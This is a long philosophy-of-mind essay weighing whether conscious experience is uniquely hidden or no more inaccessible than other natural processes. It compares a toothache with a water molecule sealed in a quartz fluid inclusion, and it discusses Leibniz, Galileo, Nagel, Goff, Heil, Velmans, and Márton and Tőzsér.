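# Is conscious experience uniquely hidden, or as accessible as any other natural process?

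## What it means for something to be accessible

Conscious experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for someone to be in a state. The ache of a toothache is an experience, and so is the smell of coffee. A person seems to know such states by having them, while everyone else must rely on what the person says and does, or on what instruments measure in the body. The uniqueness view holds that experience is inaccessible to others in a way that no other natural process is. The parity view holds that it is no more inaccessible than other natural processes, including the motion of molecules in a stone that nobody is examining.

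A subject has first-person access to an experience by having it, while anyone else learns of it through third-person access, which includes observation, instruments, testimony and inference. Heil (1998), in *Philosophy of Mind*, introduces the contrast with the old puzzle about a tree falling in an empty forest. The waves in the air are publicly observable, meaning that any suitably placed and equipped observer can check them. But although a crowd may hear the same tree, each listener's experience of the crash seems private.

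Much of the confusion arises because people use "access" to mean at least four things: having a state, observing it, inferring it from its effects, and being able to describe it fully.

### Four things called access

The simplest relation a thing can have to a state is to be in it. A person can have a toothache, and a pond can have a temperature of four degrees, whether or not anyone looks. It makes sense to call having a state a kind of access only because the person, unlike the pond, seems to learn something from it.

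Even for the person having an experience, having it and knowing about it may be two different things. *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson, 2024) reports that most philosophers think consciousness has two components, the experience itself and the subject's awareness of it. Introspection is how people form judgments about their own current experience. Someone with a bad tooth may ache for an hour before stopping to judge whether the ache is sharp or dull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets three minimal conditions for introspection: the judgment must be about something mental, about one's own mind, and about the present or very recent past. Someone who notices an angry face in the mirror and concludes "I am angry" has not introspected, since a bystander could have drawn the same conclusion in the same way.

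Scientists usually call a process observable if they can detect it with their senses or their instruments. Philosophers of science often count only what the unaided senses can detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* follows this narrower usage, on which planets and platypuses are observable, and proteins and protons are not. People know unobservable things, in this sense, through their effects, and those effects can be checked publicly. Anyone in the room can see the flash where an electron strikes a screen, though no one can see the electron itself. So being unobservable cannot by itself make experience uniquely hidden, because electrons are unobservable too.

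Inference runs from an effect back to its cause. A dentist who sees a cavity and a wince concludes that the patient is in pain, and a physicist who sees a flash on a detector concludes that an electron arrived. The conclusion is weaker the more other causes could have produced the same effect. A patient can also wince from fright, for example. The line between inference and observation is not sharp. A dentist will say that an X-ray shows the decay, while a strict philosopher of science will say that the dentist saw a pattern on a screen and inferred the decay from it.

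Finally, a full description would leave out no fact about the thing described. An infant with a toothache has the ache but cannot describe it, while an astrophysicist can say a great deal about the core of a star that nobody will ever visit. We can also reliably infer that a state is present without being able to describe it fully. In some of the hardest disputes about experience, both sides agree that a patient is in pain but disagree about whether a complete account of the patient's brain would include the ache.

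### The toothache and the pebble

Two examples make these differences easier to keep apart. One is a toothache, and the other is a water molecule that nobody is examining, sealed in a microscopic pocket inside a quartz pebble.

Such pockets exist, and geologists call them fluid inclusions. Roedder's *Natural occurrence and significance of fluids indicating high pressure and temperature* (1981) describes them as tiny volumes of fluid caught inside growing crystals. Henry Clifton Sorby, a 19th-century pioneer of studying rocks under the microscope, found small bubbles of water in the quartz of granites. Most inclusions measure from under 2 to about 20 micrometres across, according to an article in Spectroscopy Europe. A round pocket of water 10 micrometres wide would hold about 17 trillion molecules.

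Each water molecule consists of an oxygen atom bonded to two hydrogen atoms, and the bonds stretch and contract. *Time-dependent friction effects on vibrational infrared frequencies and line shapes* (2022) gives the period of one such vibration in liquid water as about 10 femtoseconds, or 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. That is a rate of about 10¹⁴ vibrations a second, though a bond does not vibrate undisturbed for a whole second, because an excited vibration loses its energy after about 190 femtoseconds, or nineteen periods.

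Mineralogists can detect the vibrations of water molecules sealed inside a stone without breaking it, though nobody could follow them by eye. A team at Peking University did this in *Raman Quantitative Measurement on the Cl Molarity of H2O-NaCl-CO2 System* (2024), using natural inclusions between 2 and 25 micrometres across. In their method, Raman spectroscopy, a laser shines into the pocket of fluid and a little of the scattered light returns with a changed wavelength. The size of the change depends on how the molecules vibrate. The team worked out how salty the water was from the pattern of its O–H stretching vibrations. Each measurement took three exposures of 30 seconds. In that time, a bond vibrating at the usual rate would go through about nine thousand trillion cycles, and the light came from a great many molecules at once, so the spectrum doesn't record any one molecule's movements.

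Giovannetti, Ryabchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time tracking of the intramolecular vibrational dynamics of liquid water*, came closer to watching the motion itself. They used infrared pulses five femtoseconds long to set water molecules vibrating in step, then tracked the oscillation with ultraviolet pulses as short as two femtoseconds. *Observing liquid water vibrations in real time* (CEA-IRAMIS, 2026), from one of the laboratories involved, describes the result as the first real-time observation of molecular vibrations in liquid water at a resolution of a few femtoseconds. Cannelli, a member of the team, reported that the water jet was five micrometres thick and that the synchronized vibration died away within about 25 femtoseconds. The experiment still measured many molecules at once, in a laboratory jet, and the detectors received ultraviolet light that had passed through the water.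 Whether that counts as observing the vibration or inferring it from its effects depends on how one defines observation.

The table sets the two cases side by side.

| Kind of access | The toothache | The molecule in the pebble |
|---|---|---|
| Having it | The patient has the ache, and seems to know it by having it. | The molecule vibrates. On most views there is nothing it is like to do so. |
| Observing it | Others can observe the tooth, the wince and the brain activity. Philosophers dispute whether anyone else could observe the ache. | Nobody is observing it. Instruments have detected the same kind of vibration in other water. |
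| Inferring it | Others infer it from speech, behaviour, the state of the tooth and brain scans. | Anyone who knows that the pocket holds water can infer it from what physicists have learned about water elsewhere. |
| Describing it fully | Philosophers dispute whether a complete physical description would include how the ache feels. | Physics supplies masses, charges, forces and frequencies. Philosophers dispute whether anything is left over. |

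The molecule has an advantage in the second row, since someone could in principle point a laser at its pocket tomorrow. It is unexamined because nobody has tried. The toothache may be different, because a scan of the patient's brain, however detailed, would show brain activity, and whether seeing that activity amounts to seeing the ache is a further question. The two cases look more alike in the third row, since in both, people rely on what they have learned elsewhere and could be wrong about the particular case.

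### Open to one person, closed to the rest

When people say that experience is special, they may mean that it is unusually accessible to its subject, unusually inaccessible to everyone else, or both. The philosopher David Chalmers made both claims in a 1995 Scientific American article. He wrote that "there is nothing we know about more directly than consciousness," but that there is no direct way to monitor it in other people.

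Philosophers call this openness privileged access. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means that a person is in a better position than anyone else to know their own mental states. But this access has limits. The encyclopedia's entry on introspection describes studies in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had shoppers explain why they had chosen a pair of stockings. The position of the stockings on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers seemed unaware of this, and some denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson still thought that people could know their current sensations with near certainty. For example, a patient may be right that their tooth hurts even if they are wrong about why they put off the dentist.

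Whether experience is closed to others is a separate question from whether it is especially open to its subject. If brain scanning one day let a dentist know a patient's ache as well as the patient does, the ache would still be open to the patient but no longer closed to others. If people turned out to be poor judges of their own experience, and nobody else could check them, experience would be closed to others without being especially open to anyone.

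A patient has privileged access to a toothache in the sense of being better placed than the dentist to know about it. This difference between people does not establish that experience is uniquely hidden. That would require a difference between processes, with the dentist worse placed to know about the ache than about a molecule. The dentist might know about both equally well, and seem badly informed about the ache only because the patient has an additional source of knowledge. Nobody has such a source for the molecule, so nobody seems badly informed about it by comparison.

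Those who think experience really is closed to outside observers often add that this is no accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who compared other minds with the past. Nobody now alive can observe the Battle of Hastings, but that is an accident of when they were born. "It is not an accident that one is not someone else," Ayer wrote in 1953. On this view, a molecule is like the battle because somebody could have been in a position to observe it, whereas a dentist could not observe a patient's ache from any place or time. Ayer's remark establishes that the dentist cannot be the patient, but it takes a further argument to show that only the patient can observe the ache.

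### A weak and a strong parity claim

The comparison with the pebble can support two very different claims.

The weak parity claim is that toothaches and molecules both go unobserved most of the time. This is true, since no one will ever examine most molecules with a laser, and most aches pass without anyone else hearing of them. But it does little to undermine the uniqueness view, because that view's defenders are talking about what others could observe, and they can accept that most of what is observable goes unobserved.

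The strong parity claim is that we never observe any process as it is in itself, only its effects on an observer. Light scatters from the water, strikes a detector and produces a line on a screen, which the experimenter sees. Something similar happens when a scanner responds to changes in a patient's brain. If this is right, then even if others can detect only the effects of the ache, that does not set experience apart, because the same is true of every process.

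The strong claim is open to dispute. One reply is that detecting a thing through its effects is observing it, and that nobody ever meant more than this by "observe". Another is that the claim, even if true, is about observing a thing and not about having it. The patient would still have the ache in a way that nobody has the molecule.

A third issue is whether there is more to a molecule than its effects. Philosophers distinguish a thing's intrinsic nature, which is what it is in itself, from its structure, which is the pattern of its relations to other things. Mathematics can describe this structure without specifying what the things are. Structural realists recommend believing in the structure that our best scientific theories describe, but not in their accounts of the natures of things. Someone who accepts this and also thinks that things have intrinsic natures will conclude that much about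 the pebble is hidden too.

### The main answers

A view about what experience is does not settle what to say about access to it. Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything, including experience, is physical. According to one version, the identity theory, a toothache is a process in the brain. A physicalist can accept this and still hold that only the patient can know the ache as the patient does. Dualism is the view that experience and physical reality are both basic and distinct. Heil argues on behalf of the identity theory that the difference between the patient's position and the dentist's need not count in favour of dualism. According to panpsychism, experience in simple forms is a basic feature of matter. In that case the first row of the table may need changing, since there might be something it is like to be some part of the molecule.

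Four answers to the main question have serious defenders.

The philosopher Philip Goff argues in Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry* that experience is the only case in which the thing to be explained is not publicly observable. If being accessible requires that kind of observability, experience is uniquely hidden.

Defenders of the parity view hold that experience is no more hidden than anything else. One of them, Heil, compares the fact that only you can have your pains to the fact that only a given refrigerator can undergo its own defrosting.

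Those who follow Bertrand Russell's and Arthur Eddington's writings from the 1920s argue that matter, not experience, is hidden. On their view, physics describes what matter does, but experience is the one case in which anyone knows what something is like from within. In *A Post-Galilean Paradigm*, Goff credits those writings with offering a way forward for the science of consciousness.

Some philosophers deny that there is any hidden object to observe. Some of them think that talk of an inner thing behind the behaviour misdescribes how words like "pain" work. Others, like Shabasson, are illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist.

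## The case that experience is uniquely hidden

Some philosophers think that a toothache would stay hidden even from someone who could see every part of the patient's brain at work. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave a famous version of this idea in the *Monadology* (1714). He asks readers to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged with its proportions unchanged until a person could walk inside, as if into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, "and never anything by which to explain a perception".

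Leibniz claims that a visitor could inspect everything in the machine and still be unable to explain why it perceives anything. If a 10-micrometre pocket of water in the pebble were enlarged a million times, it would be 10 metres across, and each molecule would be about the size of a grain of sand. A visitor to this pocket who could slow the molecules down and watch them attract, repel and vibrate could, by contrast, in principle work out why the water flows, freezes and absorbs infrared light.

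Scholars disagree about Leibniz's reasons, and *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* compares several readings. On Stewart Duncan's reading, Leibniz simply expects readers to agree that they cannot conceive how moving parts could produce a perception. That would be a weak argument, because the fault might lie in the readers' powers of conception, as Leibniz himself said in a 1702 reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle. On the reading the paper favours for the *Monadology*, the argument concerns unity. A perception represents many things in a single state, whereas a machine always consists of separate parts.

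The mill was therefore not originally an argument about how a toothache feels, and Leibniz allowed for perceptions that nobody is aware of. The argument was also aimed at a picture of matter in which everything happens through the sizes, shapes and motions of colliding particles. Physicists have since added charges and fields. Today's defenders of the uniqueness view reply that these are the same kind of property, since physicists describe them with numbers too.

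### What Galileo left out

Philip Goff traces the difficulty back to Galileo. In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo wrote that the universe is a book in the language of mathematics, with triangles, circles and other figures as its characters. Colours, tastes and smells are hard to describe in that language. In a passage that McGinn quotes in *Heat, Color, Shape, and Taste*, Galileo says that these qualities are "nothing but empty names" when applied to the object. He says they exist only in the "sensitive body" of the animal that perceives them, and would vanish without the animal. He compares them to a tickle, which is in the person who feels it and not in the hand that causes it.

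As Goff reads this, Galileo moved the qualities into the soul and put the soul outside the domain of science. Physicists could then concentrate on size, shape, location and motion, and did so with enormous success. Goff uses this history against people who say physical science has explained so much that it will surely explain experience too. If physicists succeeded by setting the qualities aside, their success is no reason to expect the same methods to work on the qualities.

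The neuroscientist Christof Koch disputes this reading of Galileo in *Reflections of a Natural Scientist on Panpsychism* (2021). According to Goff's replies to critics in *Putting Consciousness First*, Koch thinks that Goff has projected modern ideas about the mind onto Galileo, and that "sensitive body" contrasts with the "sensitive soul" of Aristotle's followers. If Galileo meant a living body, he may not have put the qualities outside nature at all. Goff answers that, according to the scholar Filip Buyse, the phrase implies an immaterial soul linked with the body. O'Grady's review of Goff's book *Galileo's Error* quotes a translation in which Galileo says the qualities "reside only in the consciousness", which sounds much closer to Goff's view than "sensitive body" does.

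Goff also says that the argument doesn't depend on what Galileo thought. This seems right, because physicists could have succeeded by ignoring the qualities whether or not Galileo meant them to. The argument depends on whether mathematics can capture the qualities, and Koch disagrees with Goff about that too. In a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Koch compares integrated information theory with panpsychism*, Koch says that quantities computed for a simple network of model neurons correspond to what it is like to look at a blank surface. Goff accepts that mathematics can map the structure of visual experience, such as how colours resemble one another, but denies that it can convey the redness of red. The knowledge argument, about a scientist who has never seen colour, is an attempt to prove that it can't.

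### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel starts from the common assumption that there is something it is like to be a bat. Most bats find their way by sonar, detecting the echoes of their own high-pitched shrieks, and humans have no sense that works like this. Someone could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, but they would only be imagining what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like from the bat's own point of view.

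Physical facts, unlike facts about experience, can be understood by creatures with very different senses. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist who has no sense of sight. The scientist could never understand how lightning looks to people, but could still understand lightning, because it is an electrical discharge and its flash is only how it appears to creatures with eyes. Scientists often make progress by setting such appearances aside. When physicists found that sound is a wave in air, they had a description that a deaf person could fully understand.

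Nagel argues that this method does not seem to work for experience. We can set aside how lightning looks and still study the electrical discharge, but how a toothache feels to the patient is what we wanted to understand. If only those who can take up a certain point of view can understand an experience, then moving away from that point of view also moves us away from the experience.

A point of view, in Nagel's sense, is a type that many individuals can share, and he says explicitly that his argument is not about privacy. One person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. For example, a dentist who has had toothache can know what a patient's ache is like, but a Martian who had never felt pain could not, however much it learned about human nerves. Similarity comes in degrees. Nagel mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane,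 and suggests that knowing what this is like might help someone roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

So if Nagel is right, experience is hidden in a way that lightning and vibrating molecules are not, but only from creatures too different from its subject. Nor did he conclude that physicalism is false. He compared the claim that experiences are physical to an ancient Greek philosopher's claim that matter is energy. It could be true, but no one at the time could have understood how. He proposed looking for new concepts that would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them, and thought that a person blind from birth might use them to learn much about seeing, though never everything.

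### Goff's argument from what scientists explain

Goff makes a stronger claim about privacy. Electrons are unobservable too, but Goff's point is that experience plays a different part in the explanation. Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, gives a compact version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. When scientists posit things that nobody can observe, such as fundamental particles, they do so to explain things that people can publicly observe.
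2. People know that experience exists because they are immediately aware of their own, and not because of any public observation or experiment.
3. So with experience, and only with experience, the thing that scientists want to explain is not itself publicly observable.
4. Experimenters can ask people what they are experiencing while scanning their brains, and so find out which brain activity goes with which experiences.
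5. A complete theory would also explain why they go together.
6. Because experience is not publicly observable, no experiment can provide this explanation.

The molecule in the pebble fits the usual pattern. Mineralogists believe that the water in such pockets vibrates, because vibrations explain the light that comes back from their lasers, along with much else that physicists have observed in other water. If someone found a better explanation of all those observations that didn't involve vibrations, mineralogists would have no reason left to believe in them. But the patient didn't come to believe in the toothache by looking for the best explanation of anything, and would still have the ache even if the dentist could explain every wince and groan by tracing signals through the nerves.

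For the dentist, though, the patient's ache is like the vibration. The dentist cannot feel it and believes in it because it explains the wince, the groan and the request for an injection. Goff's contrast appears only when someone considers their own experience. The argument therefore depends on treating what the patient is aware of as evidence that a theory must fit, in addition to what the patient says and does.

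Goff supports the claim that experiments cannot explain the link by comparing rival theories. Suppose researchers found a pattern of brain activity that occurred whenever people had toothache and at no other time. A materialist could say that the pattern is the ache. A dualist could say that a basic law of nature produces an ache whenever the pattern occurs. A panpsychist could say that simple experiences in the brain's matter combine to form an ache whenever the pattern occurs. All three would expect the same scans and reports, so no scan or report could show which was right.

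But this sort of tie also occurs elsewhere. Goff compares it to quantum mechanics, where experiments have confirmed the equations but physicists still disagree about what the equations imply about reality. Everything those physicists set out to explain is publicly observable. So even if experiments cannot settle why brain activity and experience go together, that alone does not make experience unique. If experience is unique, it must be because of the evidence that only the subject has.

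Goff thinks that this private evidence makes even the correlations hard to establish. Some researchers believe that people have experiences they cannot attend to. If so, someone could sincerely deny having an experience and be wrong. A researcher must then decide whether to trust the denial, and Goff doubts that any experiment could justify the decision. He blames this problem for the long-running dispute about whether the seat of consciousness is at the front or the back of the brain. Other scientists would treat reports as readings from an imperfect instrument that they can check against other readings.

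Goff does suggest in Scientific American, though, that experiments could make one kind of breakthrough, because conscious processes in the brain may have effects that nobody could predict from the underlying physics and chemistry. If neuroscientists found such effects, they would have a new way to locate consciousness without relying on anyone's report. They would still want to know why those processes come with experience, a question Goff thinks experiments cannot answer.

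### Are dinosaurs just as hidden?

The philosopher Matthias Michel objected in a podcast conversation with Goff that palaeontologists study dinosaurs without any special methodological difficulty, even though nobody can publicly observe dinosaurs because they no longer exist.

This is a good objection to the argument as Goff usually words it. Palaeontologists want to explain how *Tyrannosaurus* walked and why it died out, but no one can observe it doing either. So experience is not the only thing scientists want to explain but cannot publicly observe.

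Goff answers in a footnote to *Putting Consciousness First* that the grounds for believing in dinosaurs consist entirely of publicly observable data, such as bones and footprints that any trained person can examine. Some of the data about experience are private. This answers Michel, but it changes the third step of Goff's argument, which should now say that experience is the only subject for which some of the *evidence* is not publicly observable.

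This version is easier to defend, but it covers less. The dentist's evidence about the patient's ache is as public as a fossil, so people who study the experiences of others are in much the same position as palaeontologists. But the patient also has evidence that nobody else can examine, and there is no evidence of that kind in fossils or in the pebble.

### The comparison with life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the apparent uniqueness of experience may be temporary. Falk, in *The puzzle of Consciousness*, describes how Seth and other physicalists compare consciousness to life. In the 19th century, people wondered what made living things alive, and some believed in a special life force. The puzzle faded as scientists came to see life as a cluster of properties, including metabolism and reproduction. Seth suspects that the puzzle of consciousness will "dissolve" in the same way.

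Seth therefore recommends using mechanisms in the brain and body to explain why a particular experience has the character it does, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth's theory of consciousness* (2021), a summary of Seth's book *Being You*. A researcher might ask why a toothache throbs, for example, and leave aside why there is any experience at all. *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), a post on Goff's blog, quotes Seth as saying that scientists who can link mechanisms to experiences, and test the predictions that follow, "are doing just fine". Seth thinks critics also want the explanation to feel intuitively satisfying, which nobody demands in other sciences.

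In the post, Goff replies that life was a different kind of problem. To be alive is to do things such as grow and reproduce, and physical science is well suited to explaining what things do. Goff thinks that an ache also has a felt quality, which a description of what it does leaves out. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff adds that all the data about life were public from the start. Anyone with a microscope can watch yeast cells divide. Goff asks that the quality of an experience be deducible from the physical facts, unless that quality is itself a basic feature of the world, and denies that this is a demand for an intuitive explanation.

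David Chalmers had answered earlier versions of the comparison, made by the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Patricia Churchland and Paul Churchland. His *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* argues that the vitalists, who believed in a life force, doubted that a merely physical system could do what living things do. They did not ask why a system that did all those things was also alive, so biologists answered their question by explaining how organisms reproduce and sustain themselves. Chalmers treats heat similarly. Physicists explained why heat expands metal and how it passes between substances, but put off explaining why it feels hot. A theory of experience cannot put that off, because the feeling is what it is supposed to explain.

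These replies weaken the comparison. If scientists explained life by explaining what living things do, their success is poor evidence that they can explain something that isn't a matter of what things do. But Chalmers quotes no vitalists when he says it is obvious that they were asking only about functions, and people can be wrong about what kind of explanation a subject needs. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, another critic Goff replies to, points out that what people can conceive depends on their concepts, which keep changing. Goff agrees, except about consciousness. He argues that people are more certain that they have experiences than they are of any scientific fact.

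The replies also assume that there is something about experience left to explain after we have explained everything it does. Dennett denies this. Chalmers admits he takes experience for granted at this point, but argues that most people would too, so the burden of proof is on Dennett. That seems fair as a starting point, but it does not prove that Seth's approach will fail. Goff concedes in the blog post that there is no proof that neuroscience will never close the gap.

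Even if Seth's approach succeeded, it might not make experience publicly observable. A dentist who correctly predicted from a scan that a patient's ache throbs might still have inferred the throbbing rather than observed it, a doubt that doesn't arise with the yeast.

### Private evidence

Goff's argument now rests on two assumptions. One is that people's awareness of their own experience gives them data that any complete theory must fit. Dennett rejects this and holds that scientists need to explain only what is publicly observable, including what people say about their experiences. Goff thinks Dennett's view is mistaken but consistent, and sees no stable middle ground between it and Chalmers's.

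The private data need not be very detailed. Goff accepts that introspection is fallible "in all sorts of ways" and claims to be certain only that people have experiences and that these experiences have qualities. For example, a patient can be wrong about which tooth hurts and still have an ache.

The other assumption is that nobody could ever make these data public. Goff gives less support for this, mostly by observing that one can't look into someone's head and see their feelings. Goff also argues that neuroscientists could never convey in words what it is like to see red to a colour-blind colleague. Even if that is true, it shows only that one way of sharing the data fails. The dentist may not need words if, as Nagel thought, people who are similar enough can know what one another's experiences are like. Goff's argument depends on the claim, which Ayer made in comparing other minds with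 the Battle of Hastings, that it is no accident that others cannot observe the ache. The fact that nobody has yet observed another person's ache does not establish this claim.

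## The case that experience is no more hidden than anything else

John Heil thinks that a neuroscientist may be able to observe another person's experience, and that this sounds absurd only because people expect the observer to have the experience too. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he traces the apparent privacy of experience to the ordinary difference between being in a state and observing something in that state. A person who sees that water is liquid does not become liquid. Likewise, a dentist who observed a patient's ache would have no reason to start aching.

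If Heil is right, the dentist's failure to feel the ache is no sign that the ache is hidden. Others defend the parity view by pointing out that every event belongs to whatever it happens to, or that every scientific observation is somebody's experience.

### Having a state and observing it

Heil supposes that having an experience is a matter of one's brain being in a certain state, and imagines a neuroscientist observing a patient's brain in that state. Observing is also an experience, so it would be a state of the neuroscientist's own brain. Heil sees no reason why this state should resemble the one in the patient's brain. The neuroscientist could therefore observe the patient's ache while having an experience that is nothing like an ache, such as seeing bright patches on a screen.

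Heil also thinks that people confuse the qualities of an experience with the qualities of the thing experienced. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the tomato is red and round, but the experience is neither. So a neuroscientist who finds nothing red in the person's brain has not shown that the experience is somewhere else. This point is harder to apply to a toothache, because it is harder to say what, apart from the experience, has the quality of the ache.

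According to Heil, the patient doesn't observe the ache either. He says that what people misleadingly call awareness of their own experiences is "simply having or undergoing those experiences". If so, introspection doesn't give the patient a private view of the ache that the dentist lacks.

Attempts to inspect an experience give this idea some support. Tye (2007), in *Philosophical Problems of Consciousness*, describes someone looking at a tapestry who tries to attend to the visual experience instead. Many philosophers think that the person will only attend to the tapestry. They compare visual experiences to sheets of glass, which people see through but do not see. On this view, people learn that they are having an experience by attending to something else, much as a driver learns that the tank is nearly empty by looking at the gauge. Tye suggests that with bodily sensations, people attend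 to how a part of the body feels. That would let Heil locate the quality of the ache in the tooth, but not all philosophers accept this account of experience.

One person could both have a state and observe it. Tye describes an imaginary device, the autocerebroscope, that lets people watch their own brain activity on a screen. Suppose a patient wearing one saw the same neurons fire whenever a tooth throbbed. If the ache is that firing, the patient would be having the ache and watching it at the same time. Having it would still seem utterly different from watching it, since the ache would hurt and the screen would show a pattern of lights, just as it would to a dentist. Tye, whose own example is a tickle, expects the wearer to find it amazing that such activity could produce a feeling. Heil's distinction accounts for some of this amazement, because watching neurons is one experience and aching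 is another.

However, a difference between Leibniz's mill and the enlarged pocket of water weakens the comparison with water. Someone who observes a brain seems to miss how the ache feels, while someone who observes liquid water does not seem to miss anything about its being liquid.

Heil's second essay on the subject, IAI's *Could consciousness be a brain process?*, suggests a reply. A table is solid, coloured and smooth, while physicists describe it as mostly empty space with a few colourless particles in it. Heil says that nobody can derive truths about tables from truths about particles, but that it would be strange to conclude from this that a table could not be a cloud of particles. The example helps less than it seems to, because physicists can explain why a table holds up a plate but have more trouble explaining why it looks brown or feels smooth, which are facts about how people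 experience tables.

Because Heil begins by supposing that experiences are brain states, the argument cannot establish that they are. A dualist can accept everything Heil says about having and observing experiences, and add that the neuroscientist has observed only the brain activity that accompanies the ache. The second essay has a suitably modest subtitle, "Dualism may not be false, but it isn't required". Still, Heil has removed a bad reason for thinking that experience is uniquely hidden. Looking at a brain would not hurt whether or not the observer had succeeded in observing the ache, so the absence of pain is not evidence that the ache is hidden.

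The physicist Carlo Rovelli similarly argues in *There Is No ‘Hard Problem Of Consciousness’* that the contrast between first-person and third-person accounts is "a normal perspectival difference". An event in a brain affects that brain differently from how it affects an outside observer, and Rovelli thinks it would be strange if it appeared the same to both. The word "perspective" can mislead here, because two hikers who see a mountain from different sides can change places, but the dentist cannot change places with the patient. Heil's terms fit better, since the patient is the one the event is happening to, not someone better placed to see it.

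### Your pain and the stone's fall

Nobody can have another person's toothache. They might have an ache that felt just like it, but that would be a second ache. Tye uses this fact to pose a problem for physicalists. Houses and cars can change owners, dogs and tables can belong to nobody, and a leg can still exist after it has been cut off. But a pain must belong to somebody, and nobody else could have had that very pain. It is hard to see how an ordinary physical thing could have an owner in this way.

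One reply is to compare pains with events rather than objects. A house is a thing, but an ache is something that happens, and events normally belong to whatever they happen to. Márton and Tőzsér (2016), in *Physicalism and the Privacy of Conscious Experience*, associate this reply with Tye and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. A person's laughter and walk belong to that person as necessarily as their pains do, and a stone's fall belongs necessarily to that stone. The stone beside it may also fall, but that is a different fall. If an ache is private only in the sense that it belongs to the patient, then the vibration of a molecule in a pebble is just as private to that molecule.

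An event that belongs to one person can still be easy for others to know about. According to Schroeder (2024), in *Can I Have Your Pain?*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny made this point with sneezes, blushes and smiles. Your sneeze cannot be mine, but I can still know about it. Schroeder objects that this is easier to accept for sneezes and blushes than for pains, because pains are not visible events in physical space in the way that sneezes and blushes are.

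Schroeder's objection also applies to the falling stone, which anyone nearby can watch. The molecule in the pebble is a better example because its vibration belongs to it alone and nobody can see it, yet physicists know a good deal about such vibrations. So an event that belongs to only one thing and is invisible can still be investigated. Pains would differ more seriously if they were not in physical space at all, but a physicalist who thinks an ache is a brain process will deny that.

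Márton and Tőzsér set the falling stone aside because they think people can mean two things by calling experience private. One is necessary ownership, meaning that every experience has at least one subject and could not exist without that subject having it. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought it absurd that a pain could exist with no one to feel it. A fall also can't exist without something that falls, so the stone is a good counterexample to the claim that necessary ownership is unique to minds.

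The other is exclusive access, which means that every experience has at most one subject, because only that subject can feel it. Márton and Tőzsér think this is closer to what people ordinarily have in mind. The comparison with the stone does not address exclusive access, because a stone falls without feeling its fall and so has no access to it.

Márton and Tőzsér conclude that exclusive access is inconsistent with physicalism. If an ache is a physical process, then two people who shared all the parts of the brain responsible for it would share a single ache. A physicalist must therefore say that exclusive access is "only a contingent feature of our physical make-up", and that people cannot feel one another's aches because their brains are not connected in the right way. Márton and Tőzsér leave open whether physicalism is true. On their view, we must either give up the idea that an experience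 can have only one subject or accept that experiences belong to an immaterial mind.

Márton and Tőzsér extend the argument to property dualism, the view that physical processes give rise to non-physical properties according to laws of nature. A property dualist might say that a shared brain process would produce two exactly similar aches, one for each person. They answer that the same process might then produce hundreds of indistinguishable aches in one person, which they find implausible. This part of their case is weaker, because a property dualist could propose a law that gives each subject exactly one ache.

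For physicalists, this verdict supports the parity view more strongly than the falling stone does. It means the dentist cannot feel the ache because of how human bodies happen to be built, and many other processes are inaccessible for similar reasons. But it will not persuade anyone whose belief in the uniqueness view rests on rejecting physicalism.

Raleigh also points out, in *Phenomenal Privacy, Similarity and Communicability*, that owning an experience is different from being the only one who could feel it. Perhaps someone else could feel a patient's very ache while it still belonged to the patient, much as a guest can sit in the host's chair. This possibility is compatible with Ayer's remark that it is no accident that one is not someone else.

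### Whose observation is it?

Velmans (2007) argues in *An Epistemology for the Study of Consciousness* that an observation is itself an experience. He therefore finds it misleading to contrast private experiences with public observations, as defenders of the uniqueness view do.

The psychologist Velmans asks readers to imagine an experiment in which a subject looks at a light and reports what she experiences, while an experimenter observes the light and monitors her brain. By convention, the experimenter is making public observations and the subject is having private experiences. The two can swap roles by turning their heads. The light looks the same to each of them as before, but by the same convention, what the experimenter sees is now a private experience instead of a public observation. Velmans calls this absurd and concludes that the light the subject experiences and the light the experimenter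 observes do not differ in kind.

Using instruments does not avoid the problem. An unattended spectrometer might record the light from the pebble, but on Velmans's account nobody has observed anything until someone reads the record, and reading it is an experience. In that sense, observing molecules is as private as feeling a toothache. Velmans quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman, who concluded in 1936 that "science is only my private science".

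Velmans thinks this is not the whole story, because anyone suitably placed can observe the light itself. People with similar eyes and brains also presumably have similar experiences when they look at it. Most people, for example, see light with a wavelength of 700 nanometres as red and light of 500 nanometres as green. Nobody can be certain that red looks the same to everyone, but if two observers give the same report, physicists assume they have made the same observation. So an experience can be public in the sense that different people have similar private experiences and can compare their reports.

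Experiences that we call private can be public in this sense too. If many patients report that an anaesthetic has removed their pain, or many people report a green after-image after staring at a red spot, researchers can repeat the result with new subjects. Velmans thinks that physicists and psychologists both follow the basic rule that anyone who carries out certain procedures should observe or experience certain results.

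This is a good defence of using people's reports in science. Psychologists have often worried about trusting their subjects' reports while taking their own for granted, and Velmans is right that the experimenters' reports also describe experiences. But it does little to support the parity view. Velmans compares one person's experience with another's and finds them equally private, whereas the parity view compares experience with processes such as the vibration of a molecule. Two mineralogists who study the spectrum from the pebble have separate experiences, but both can examine the same pocket of water. When two patients have toothache, the experiences themselves are what we want to know about, and neither patient can feel the other's.

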